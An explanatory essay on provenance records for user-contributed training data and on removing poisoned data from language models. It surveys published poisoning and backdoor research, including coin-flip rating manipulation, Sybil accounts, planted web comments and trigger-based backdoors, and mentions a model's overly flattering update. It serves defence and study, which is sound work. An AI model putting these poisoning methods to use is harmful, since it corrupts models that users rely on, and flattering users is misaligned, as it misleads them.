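# Provenance tracking for user-contributed training data and the removal of harmful contributions from trained models

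## User contributions, poisoned data and what removal requires

Provenance tracking for training data means recording where each item came from, what the developer did to it, and when it entered training. Developers can use these records, among other things, to repair a model that harmful data has damaged. Many AI models learn from material that members of the public supply, and some of that material is harmful, either through carelessness or by design. A developer who discovers the damage after training has to identify which items caused it and who sent them, then undo what the model learned from them.

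A *contribution* is one item that a user supplies for training, such as a post, a file, a rated conversation or a model update. Its *source* is the account, device, website or organisation it came from, and many contributions can share one source. *Targeted removal* means undoing the effect of chosen contributions on a model while keeping the rest of what it learned. A rough account of how training works helps explain why this is hard and why records made before training might matter.

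### How an example ends up in the weights

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its *weights*, often billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little. The training program feeds the model an example, say a stretch of text with the next word hidden, and computes a *loss*, a single number for how far the model's output was from the desired one. It then computes the *gradient* of the loss, which gives, for every weight, the direction and strength with which a small change would raise the loss. Each weight moves a short way in the opposite direction:

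w_new = w_old − η · ∇L(w_old)

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. In practice the program averages the gradient over a batch of examples before each step and repeats this many times.

Chat models are trained in stages, starting with pretraining on large amounts of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the stages that follow. The company first trains the pretrained model on good replies written by people or by existing models. It then has the model write its own replies, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring replies more likely. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be one of those signals.

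Once the program has taken a step, it no longer needs the example. The example's effect persists as a small adjustment spread across the weights, and every later step starts from the adjusted weights. Deleting the file from storage does not change the weights. The developer also cannot undo the effect just by subtracting the example's gradient, because the program computed all the later gradients at weights that the example had already changed.

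Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, write that deleting information from a model "is not like deleting data from a database". They note that a training dataset does resemble a database, since a developer can find an item and delete it before training begins. After training, the reliable way to remove the item is to train a new model from scratch without it, which is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models.

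### What users supply, and what the developer knows about them

Users reach training data by four main routes, and the developer's knowledge of the contributor differs a good deal between them.

**Public posts and code.** Developers collect text from the open web, including text that visitors leave on pages they do not own. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would reach the training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with planted text, using stored copies to avoid touching live sites. About 72% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%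 of pages, about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

For a comment crawled from a website, the developer typically has the page's address and the date of the crawl. Any account name stays with the website, and the address leads to the site's owner rather than the commenter. Code is a little easier to trace, since a public repository usually displays a username. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was later trained on, which gave users a way past its safety guardrails.

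**Conversations and ratings.** OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) has applied the same policy to individual users of Copilot, a coding assistant, since 24 April 2026. The data GitHub lists includes prompts, surrounding code, accepted suggestions and user ratings.

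A service with logins can link a conversation to an account as it happens, but that link may not be kept in the training set. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company keeps rated conversations for up to five years, detaches them from the user's ID before using them, and does not combine them with the user's other chats. This protects privacy, but unless some other identifier survives, an investigator who finds one poisoned rating cannot look up the rest from the same account.

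Services without logins have less information for identifying contributors. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, released a million conversations from a website that required no registration. They counted users by internet (IP) address, but the fields they list for each released record don't identify the user. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, did release scrambled ("hashed") IP addresses and browser details, but noticed that some users' addresses changed mid-conversation, so one person can look like several. Several people can also look like one if they share an address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which used a later and larger release of WildChat, discarded 677,000 conversations that probably came from shared networks, and still advised caution about any result that treats an address as a person.

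**Crowdsourced labels.** Developers also recruit people to write, compare or label examples. Zheng and colleagues list 143 contributors for one Anthropic dataset of 338,704 conversations, an average of almost 2,400 each. When the group is this small, a single contributor can have a large influence on the data. Developers who pay annotators normally have an account for each one, so the source is easier to identify here than for other kinds of contribution. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an annotator's label on a request for bomb-making instructions being changed from harmful to harmless.

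**Federated updates.** In *federated learning*, participants called *clients*, such as phones or hospitals, keep their data and send model updates to a central server, which combines them. The server's operator may know which client sent an update but cannot see the examples behind it. If the system uses *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates, the operator cannot inspect individual updates either. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists such distributed training among the conditions that make poisoning harder to detect and attribute.

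### Data poisoning and backdoors

*Data poisoning* means supplying training data chosen to make the trained model misbehave. In the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST (2025), the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. NIST uses *model poisoning* only for attacks on the model's parameters, including malicious updates from clients in federated learning.

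Some poisoning makes a model worse overall, and ordinary performance tests usually detect it. A *backdoor* is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when the input contains a particular trigger, so a tester who does not know the trigger may never see the misbehaviour. In the first published case, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels. The resulting classifier mislabelled pictures that contained the patch.

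Poisoning through ratings is less obvious, since a chat user does not write the model's replies. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed a way round this. Their simulated attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give one answer on heads and another on tails, where one of the answers is false, for instance that an invented animal called a "wag" exists. Whenever the false answer comes up, the attacker clicks thumbs-up. One training method they tested, KTO, assigns each rated reply the loss

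1 − σ( f · β · (r − z) )

where f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, r is the logarithm of how much likelier the reply is under the current model than under a frozen earlier copy, z is a baseline for the model's overall drift from that copy, β is a scaling constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For a reply with a thumbs-up, the loss falls as r rises, so training makes the false answer more probable.

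The attacker uses the coin flip to make the model give the false answer some of the time. If the model never gave that answer, the attacker would have nothing to reward, and if it always did, training could hardly make the answer more likely. The attacker can also attach an ordinary question to the coin-flip prompt, so that the model also favors the false answer when someone later asks that question alone.

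After such training, the models repeated the false claims in quite different contexts. Their general ability hardly changed. In a run where the researchers inserted the poisoned examples directly, the score on a broad knowledge test went from 63.2% to 62.9%. Like any other item in the log, a poisoned one consists of a prompt, a reply in the model's own words and a rating. A coin-flip prompt might look odd to a reviewer, but chatbot users often write odd prompts.

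### Provenance, attribution and unlearning

A *provenance record* is stored information on where a contribution came from, what was done to it and where it entered training. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies advise organisations to log the path of data through an AI system in an append-only, cryptographically signed database, partly because this helps to identify the sources of maliciously modified data. They also advise holding user feedback to the same security standards as other training data. Signatures expose tampering that happens after a contribution arrives, but a contribution that was poisoned from the start still receives a valid signature.

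*Data attribution* estimates which training examples caused a given model behaviour. One tool for it is the *influence function*, a formula that estimates how a model's output would change if a training example were removed. Attribution differs from provenance, which concerns where an example came from. A developer may learn from a provenance record that a conversation came from a certain account and entered the March training run, but not whether it changed the model. Attribution may rank the same conversation first among the likely causes of a behaviour without identifying its author.

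Provenance fails when nobody recorded where a contribution came from, or when the recorded account hides who was really behind it. Attribution is an estimate, so it can be wrong even when every record is complete and accurate.

*Unlearning* covers any procedure that changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines this aim formally. Let D be the full training data, D_f the part to forget, and D_r the remainder. The unlearning procedure takes the original model and D_f as inputs, and its output should be indistinguishable from a model trained on D_r alone. The procedure therefore requires D_f to be identified beforehand, which is reasonable when a known customer requests deletion, but may be most of the work when the data came from an anonymous attacker.

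Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing data's influence from *suppressing* unwanted outputs, for example with a filter. A developer can block a bad answer without tracing it to the users whose contributions caused it. However, the filter works only for outputs that somebody anticipated, and the poisoned contributions remain in the dataset for the next training run.

### From record to repair

In an invented case, the *chat-service example*, a company trains its model on 1,000,000 rated conversations from 200,000 accounts. One attacker runs 50 *Sybil accounts*, which are accounts that one person runs to look like many people. The attacker has used each to submit 20 poisoned conversations, for a total of 1,000, or 0.1% of the data. The other 199,950 accounts are honest and supplied 999,000 conversations, about five each. This scale is realistic, since WildChat has 1,039,785 conversations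 from 204,736 IP addresses and LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million from 210,479.

To repair the model, the company has six tasks, and each depends on what came before.

| Task | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Access to contributions as they arrive | A provenance record for each one |
| Notice a fault | The trained model, with tests or user complaints | An input that reproduces the misbehaviour |
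| Trace it | That input, the stored training data and the records | Suspect contributions or sources |
| Decide the full extent | The suspects, and records that link them to others | A list of contributions to remove |
| Remove | The list, the remaining data and often an earlier saved model | A changed model |
| Check | The changed model, the original fault and the list | Evidence on whether the effect has gone and the rest has survived |

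*Traceback* means working from an observed fault back to the contributions or sources behind it. Suppose it leads the company to one poisoned conversation. The *identified fraction*, the share of all poisoned contributions that the investigator has found, is then 1 in 1,000. If the company kept account identifiers, it can find the other 19 conversations from that account and reach 2%. To reach 100%, it has to connect the account with 49 others that look unrelated, using whatever else it recorded at the time. Volume alone would be a poor guide because, although twenty conversations is four times the average here, many honest people also use a chatbot more than average.

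Some repairs need less than this. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later judged that a new reward signal based on users' ratings had probably contributed, in combination with other changes. It finished the release on 25 April, noticed the problem over the weekend and began restoring the previous version on the 28th. Such a rollback requires a saved earlier model but no knowledge of individual contributors. It also discards everything else in the update, which in this case included work on memory and fresher data. Account-level records would have helped little, because there was no set of malicious ratings to find. Knowing which signals had gone into which version, a coarser form of provenance, did help the diagnosis.

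After the final check, the company may have to go back to its records. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. Tests of a model's outputs cannot establish whether information is gone or merely hidden, so Jang adjusted the models' internal features as they ran to see whether they could recover the forgotten class of images. For most methods, they largely could. Even retraining from a pretrained model left the class recoverable, because the pretrained model already contained the relevant features. These were ordinary visual features, not ones planted by an attacker, but a company that retrains from a saved model would face the same difficulty. It needs to know whether any poisoned contribution entered training before the model was saved.

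## How little poison is enough and how much of it must be found

The fewer poisoned contributions an attacker needs to change a model, the larger the share of them a developer has to find to undo the change. If a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor, a developer who deletes most of a larger batch and retrains may still leave enough to plant it again.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to measure poison mainly as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 billion *tokens* (words and pieces of words), 0.1% of which were poison. They tried to plant four kinds of misbehaviour, then gave the models the further training that produces a chatbot. Writing gibberish, repeating private instructions, and favouring a chosen product or false fact all survived this training, but complying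 with harmful requests did not. Gibberish survived even when poison made up only 0.001% of the data.

Measuring poison as a percentage of the training data makes large models look safer, because they are usually trained on more data. An attacker would need 100 million tokens to poison 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, but a billion to poison 0.1% of one ten times larger. However, Zhang and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same amount of data, so their results could not show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned documents mattered.

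Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). The standard run for each size used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data and ran every combination three times.

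Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish. To detect this, the researchers used *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. For a text of n tokens it is

exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

where p is the probability that a model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely options. The researchers compared the models' output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

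The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the dataset, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would make up for the additional clean text.

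They found the same pattern with two other behaviours. In one experiment, they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. They varied the poison between 0.1% and 5% of the data, and the attack's success still depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another, they fine-tuned a finished chat model, training it further on a smaller dataset, so that it would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

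The main experiment tested a very simple behaviour, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns such a model into a chatbot. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also says that getting any material into a training set is harder for an attacker than producing enough documents, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

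### How the number changes with the behaviour

Later experiments support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage for backdoors, but they don't support 250 as a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a 4-billion-parameter AI agent issue a hidden call to a software tool. A run counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, although 750 examples made up almost half of the smallest dataset. Success became common with about 1,000 or more. Near the boundary, success depended on the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets details such as the order of the data, so two developers with identical poisoned data could get different results.

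In these runs, clean data instead taught the model to misbehave only when the trigger was present. An attacker who supplied more poison than there was clean data would produce a model that misbehaved even without the trigger, which testers would notice.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more demanding attack. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to train the models as agents and checked whether they would still issue the attacker's chosen command. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 1.4% of the prompts that contained the trigger, even though the researchers counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. This was a single run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so the exact figure is unreliable.

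The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 with which Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish, but their effect was barely measurable. The behaviour in the agent experiment was more complex, and the backdoor also had to survive several rounds of clean training. The two teams also measured success differently, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributed.

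With about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the data, the same trigger worked on 10.5% of prompts. Another trigger, which can occur naturally in a user's request, worked on 92.7%. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters trained on the same amount of poison, this second trigger worked on only 13.1%. Larger models were more vulnerable throughout this experiment.

At least one kind of poisoning seems to depend on the percentage of examples that are poisoned. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, planted a subtle liking for a chosen subject and found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, which is 40% in both cases. A developer who discovers a fault therefore can't look up how many poisoned contributions caused it, although for backdoors it would be unwise to rely on clean data to dilute the poison.

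### Poison through ratings

The attackers in these experiments wrote the poisoned text themselves. Chat users have less control because they supply only prompts and ratings, but an attacker can prompt the model so that it sometimes gives a false answer, and reward that answer when it appears. Hillel and colleagues tested this with false claims about invented animals and other fictional entities, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them poisoned. The model chose the planted claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on whether the attacker had also attached an ordinary question to the prompts.

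Hillel and colleagues then varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data, this time with false financial news. The model chose the planted answer 34% of the time without any poison and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. They suggest that the poisoned ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings mostly concern unrelated matters and do little to push it back.

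Multiple-choice questions overstate how well the attack would work in normal use because they show the model the false answer. The 2026 version of the paper adds tests in which the model answers in its own words. With up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the fictional entities and the financial news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time.

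Insecure code was easier to plant. With 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote a known security flaw into 60% of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks. The insecure pattern was probably already in its training data, so the attacker only had to make it more likely, whereas the invented animal contradicted the model's usual output. When the researchers replaced KTO with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies, they reported planted answers in 11% of multiple-choice responses and 5% of free-text responses. These figures are much lower than those for KTO, although the researchers call the effects comparable.

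According to Hillel and colleagues, a single user without special access could do this. In the chat-service example, the attacker has supplied 1,000 poisoned conversations, ten times as many as in the 73% result. But the company has 999,000 clean ones, about a hundred times the largest number that Hillel and colleagues describe. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 100,000 clean examples, and the attacker wrote the full text of the poisoned examples. 1,000 poisoned ratings could plausibly change a model trained on a million, particularly if they encouraged something the model already did occasionally, but these experiments do not show this.

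Ratings can also do harm when nobody intends it, as they probably did in OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update. No contributor is malicious in such a case, so the identified fraction has no meaning.

### Organised poisoning of web data

Some people now try to poison web data as a form of protest. Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026 and has a group on Reddit, encourages website operators to serve corrupted material to the crawlers that collect training data. Its stated aim is to damage AI models, but that isn't evidence that it has damaged any. To measure the effect, someone would have to know how much of the material passed a developer's filters and compare the resulting model with one trained without it.

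Graf and colleagues estimated that a comment planted on a random web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. They calculated that getting n poisoned pages into the data takes about n/p attempts, where p is the inclusion probability. For 250 pages that is roughly 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. However, their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the controlled 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so the same number of comments would contain far less poison.

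Whether poison reaches the model also depends on its route into the training data. Graf and colleagues found that text in automated advertisements would not reach the training data, because it does not appear in the plain text that developers extract from a page. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In a test, this rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims that favoured one company over another.

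Planted comments of this last kind made the base models that Graf and colleagues trained prefer the attacker's chosen company. After clean instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, a model with 65 million parameters retained about 40% of the effect and one with 709 million retained less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with larger models keeping more of the backdoor. One possible reason is that a general preference can show up in ordinary conversations, so training on them can weaken it, whereas a backdoor's trigger may never appear in clean training data.

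A campaign to make models worse in general has a different goal from either of these attacks, so the figure of 250 documents is little help in estimating its chances. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) addresses this goal more directly by measuring how perplexity on clean text rises with the percentage of corrupted training text. It reports that the size of the effect depends on the model's size and how far training has progressed. This evidence comes from datasets deliberately corrupted in a laboratory, so it does not show that volunteers could corrupt enough of the web to matter.

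In an organised campaign, the source may be one supplier whose material appears on sites run by hundreds of different operators, just as one attacker may run 50 chat accounts. A list of web addresses would not reveal the connection unless the developer had also kept the text or some other sign of its common origin.

### Retraining from a partial list

The usual unlearning problem starts with a complete list of what to remove. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied a developer who knows that someone has manipulated the data but has found only part of the manipulation. If S_m is the set of all manipulated examples and S_f is the set that the developer has found, the identified fraction is

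α = |S_f| / |S_m|

They judged each repair by the model's accuracy on the affected inputs, such as images that contain a trigger, and by its accuracy on everything else, because a repair that removes a backdoor but ruins the model's ordinary performance is of little use.

In one test, researchers added a white patch to 500 images (1%) in a standard collection of 50,000 small training images and labelled all 500 as a single class. A classifier trained on this data assigned new images with the patch to that class. The researchers then deleted some of the poisoned images and retrained from scratch. Deleting less than 80% of them brought no improvement, and they report that even 80% was not enough. The remaining 100 poisoned images, about 0.2% of the data, could plant the backdoor again.

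Retraining is the usual standard for unlearning, but here it failed because the remaining data still contained poison. Faster methods that try to imitate retraining had the same problem, since they try to preserve the effects of all data not listed for removal.

The relation between the two quantities at the start of this section is simple if a fault has a threshold. Let P be the total number of poisoned contributions and R the number that can stay in the data without restoring the fault. Retraining works when (1 − α)P is no more than R, so the developer needs

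α ≥ 1 − R/P

The table shows the result for two values of R, 100 and 700. A remainder of 100 was harmless in the 250-document experiment, and 700 is below the lowest number that worked in *SilentCall*.

| Poisoned contributions in total | Share to find if 100 can stay | Share to find if 700 can stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 98% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 93% |

An attacker can therefore make retraining harder by supplying more poison than the attack needs. Real thresholds are less sharp than the one in the formula, and a developer would rarely know R in advance.

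In the chat-service example, suppose the company finds 40 of the attacker's 50 accounts. It removes 800 poisoned conversations, an identified fraction of 80%, and leaves 200. The same number raised the planted answer from 5% to 51% or more in the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, although the company's clean data would dilute the poison much more. The company could not assume that retraining had solved the problem, so it would have to test the new model for the original fault and keep looking for the other ten accounts.

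Some faults have no threshold. Goel and colleagues also tested a manipulation without a trigger, in which they swapped the labels of half the images in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. The more of the wrong labels they removed, the more retraining helped. An incomplete list of bad examples is therefore still worth acting on when the errors are diffuse, whereas removing half the poison behind a backdoor may achieve nothing.

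### Removing a backdoor without the full list

One method in the same study did not need most of the poison. *Selective Synaptic Dampening*, or SSD, leaves out retraining and edits the weights directly. For each weight it estimates how strongly the model's performance on the identified poison depends on that weight, and does the same for the training data as a whole. Call these two values F and A. If F is greater than t · A, where t is a threshold that the developer chooses, the method changes the weight w as follows:

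w_new = w · min( λ · A/F, 1 )

The constant λ controls the strength of the change. The method shrinks weights that matter much more for the poison than for the rest of the data and leaves the others unchanged. The undiscovered poison has little influence on A because it makes up a small part of the data. The model also cannot relearn the backdoor, since it does not train on the contaminated data again.

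SSD largely restored the correct answers on images with the patch when Goel and colleagues gave it only 10% of the poisoned images (50 of 500). However, accuracy on other images fell by an average of about 9 percentage points on this dataset and 3 on a second one with 100 classes. On the swapped labels, the method failed completely. Goel and colleagues found a few weights that mattered far more for the patch than for anything else, but no such group for the swapped labels. This makes sense because a patch that always leads to the same class is a simple connection that a few weights can carry, while telling cats from dogs involves much of what the model has learned.

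*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) reduced the damage. It changed how the method estimates importance, so that a few extreme values were less likely to make the method shrink useful weights. It also added a procedure for choosing the settings, which gradually strengthens the edits and measures how the model's accuracy on the known poison falls. The known poison serves as a substitute for the unknown poison, which the developer can't test.

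They tested with 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the data poisoned, and with anywhere from one poisoned image to all of them identified. On average, their method removed 93.7% of the poison's effect, compared with 83.4% for SSD and 40.7% for retraining. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points instead of 5.7. The method also worked well on two other types of poison and a larger image collection. However, it is designed for poison triggers, so these results don't solve the problem of the swapped labels.

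A more recent method succeeded with a small identified fraction while continuing to train on the remaining data. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, developed a method called RELOAD for developers who have already deleted the data they want the model to forget. It relies on the fact that the gradient for a whole dataset is the sum of the gradients for its parts:

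∇L(forget) = ∇L(all) − ∇L(retain)

If the developer saved the gradient for all the data at the end of training, it can calculate the gradient for the deleted data without having that data. RELOAD takes one step to raise the loss on the deleted data, resets the weights most closely connected with that data, and then trains the model on what remains. In an image test with 100 poisoned examples, it restored high accuracy on the affected images when the researchers had identified only ten of the examples. On a dataset with more classes, another method did better but needed much more computation.

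RELOAD depends on a gradient from the training process, which most discussions of provenance leave out. A developer who still has the identified examples can calculate it later, but one who deleted them for privacy reasons must have saved it during training. The method also used a list of the examples to retain, so the developer still has to distinguish the known poison from everything else.

These results come from image classifiers, and it is uncertain how well they carry over to chat models. Newatia and colleagues also tested language models, but in those tests they removed information about fictional authors, not poison. The method worked when they removed information about 1% of the authors. At 5% or 10%, it still removed the information, but the models lost general ability. A false claim spread through many kinds of conversation might resemble the swapped labels more than the white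 patch, in which case editing a few weights would not remove it.

Goel and colleagues also assumed that the identified examples were a random sample of all the manipulated ones, which may not be true in a real investigation. A developer could obtain such a sample by carefully checking a random part of the dataset, but not by following one suspicious account. In the chat-service example, the 20 conversations from the first account might all use similar wording or concern one topic, while the other 49 accounts used other wording or covered other topics. An edit based on those 20 could leave much of the attack in place, even if a random 2% would have been enough.

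### Whether provenance is a precondition

The argument that targeted removal requires provenance starts from the fact that retraining works only if the developer finds enough of the poison, which for a large attack can mean almost all of it. Inspecting contributions one at a time is unlikely to find that much, because poisoned ratings can look like ordinary ratings and, as Hu and colleagues showed, poisoned documents can read like ordinary technical writing. The poisoned contributions may be connected by their origin, such as the account that sent them or the time they arrived. If nobody recorded that information, the developer may have no way to use one poisoned item to find the rest.

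This argument is convincing for retraining, but Goel and colleagues point out that a developer might use the identified examples to train a detector for the others. They expect this to work when many examples have been identified and the manipulation is easy to recognise. Results from learning theory suggest that it may be impossible when few have been identified and the manipulation is subtle, which is what a careful attacker would aim for. Provenance is therefore not the only way to extend the list of identified examples, but it is most useful in this second case, where a detector is least likely to work.

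The developer's list of suspect contributions can also include honest ones, as long as it includes enough of the poison. Suppose the company in the chat-service example can narrow its search to 10,000 conversations that contain all 1,000 poisoned ones. Deleting the whole group would remove 9,000 honest conversations, less than 1% of its clean data. Fairly coarse records, such as the week a conversation arrived or the channel it came through, could be enough if the attack was concentrated in one week or channel. If the attacker spread the conversations evenly over time and among ordinary users, the same approach would require deleting many more honest conversations.

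SSD, Potion and RELOAD removed backdoors with 10% or less of the poison identified, which is an objection to the argument. A developer who used them would not need to know who contributed the rest of the poison, or even who contributed the identified part. This refutes the strong claim that removal always requires complete records of every source, since removing a simple trigger from an image classifier does not.

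All three methods still need some correctly identified examples of the poison, and a developer can identify them only if it has kept the training data or can otherwise separate the poison's effect from that of the other data. The researchers had planted the poison and knew where it was, so none of the experiments started with a user's complaint and worked back to those first examples. Attribution methods, which a later section examines, might supply those examples without any information about accounts, but their estimates would have to be accurate enough to base an edit on.

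The methods also repair only the model. The undiscovered poison stays in the company's data, and companies train new models regularly. If the company edited its current model using the 100 poisoned conversations it had found and left the other 900 in its log, the next model it trained on that log could acquire the same backdoor.

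## What to record about each contribution

A company that finds 100 poisoned conversations in its log has to look up who sent them, what else came from the same source and which of its models were trained on them. It can do this only if it stored the information when the conversations arrived and kept it attached while its programs turned raw text into training data. Keeping it attached is harder, because engineers write those programs to improve the text, and several of the usual steps discard its history.

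### The fields of a record

The table sets out a workable record for one contribution, with the later task that fails if a field is missing.

| Field | What to store | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | A fingerprint of the item as it arrived, and another of the text the model trained on | Tracing: nobody can match a suspect training text to its record |
| Source identifier | The account, client, repository or website, usually under a pseudonym | Deciding the extent: one poisoned conversation does not lead to the other 19 from its account |
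| Time and channel | When the item arrived and by what route, such as a rating button or a web crawl | Deciding the extent when an attacker uses many accounts, and choosing a saved model that predates the attack |
| Consent or licence | The terms that applied on arrival, and any later withdrawal | Removal: the company cannot tell which items it may use when it retrains |
| Transformations | Each filter, edit or merger, with the program's version and the item's duplicates | Deciding the extent: the search misses copies, and nobody can rebuild the dataset |
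| Training use | Each model version that used the item, and at which training steps | Removal and checking: the company does not know which models to repair |
| Parents | For data that a model wrote, scored or selected, the version of that model | Removal: the effect survives in later models |

The first field uses a *cryptographic hash*, a function that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Changing one letter of a conversation produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts with the same hash. Anyone who has the item can recompute its hash, so the hash can identify the item wherever it is stored.

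A company can compute hashes and record the time itself, but it often has to infer other fields, such as the licence. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the second version of The Stack, a public collection of source code from the hosting site GitHub. The team had no repository-level licence information for 96.93% of repositories, so they ran a program that looks for licence texts among the files. A record should distinguish what the contributor declared from what a program inferred, and include the program's version in case the program turns out to be wrong.

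Arrival times can help even when the source identifiers are misleading. If the attacker in the chat-service example ran all 50 accounts from one script, the conversations might arrive on the same few nights through the same version of the app.

### Where processing breaks the link

The Stack is a code dataset whose makers document their processing in unusual detail. BigCode, a project led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released the first version in 2022. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* describes the third version, which came out in 2026 and contains over 110 terabytes of code from 224 million repositories. Suppose a user puts a poisoned file of 1,500 tokens into one of those repositories.

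The crawler copies a single snapshot of each repository, without its editing history. Hugging Face stores the repository's name and the identifier of the *commit* (saved state) that the crawler copied. An investigator can trace the poisoned file to a repository, but needs the editing history to find out who wrote the poisoned lines, and that history is available only if the repository is still online.

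A program then cleans the text by replacing names, email addresses, passwords and similar details with placeholders. The pipeline assigns each file's hash before this step, so if the program changes anything, the hash no longer matches the text that the model trains on. A record therefore needs two hashes, one from before cleaning and one from after. In the GitHub discussions that they added to the second version's training data, Lozhkov and colleagues replaced each username with a counter that restarts in every discussion, so the same person may be participant 1 in one discussion and participant 3 in another.

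Removing duplicates does more damage, because public code consists largely of copies. BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack* reports that the project downloaded 51.76 billion files for the first version, of which 5.28 billion were distinct, an average of almost ten copies per distinct file.

Finding exact copies only requires comparing hashes. To find *near*-duplicates, the third version's pipeline breaks each file into overlapping runs of five tokens. If A and B are the sets of runs in two files, their *Jaccard similarity* is

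J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of runs the files share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. Changing one token in the middle of a file with 100 distinct runs alters five of the runs. The old and new files then share 95 runs out of 105, a similarity of 0.90.

Comparing every pair among billions of files would take too long, so the pipeline estimates J with MinHash. MinHash puts all possible runs into a random order and records which of each file's runs comes first. The probability that two files have the same first run is J, so the share of matches across 256 random orders is a good estimate of J. The pipeline groups files with an estimated similarity of at least 0.7 into clusters and keeps one file from each for training. It keeps the file whose repository has the most stars (bookmarks by other users), and breaks ties by the number of forks (copies of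 the repository), then the licence and the repository's age.

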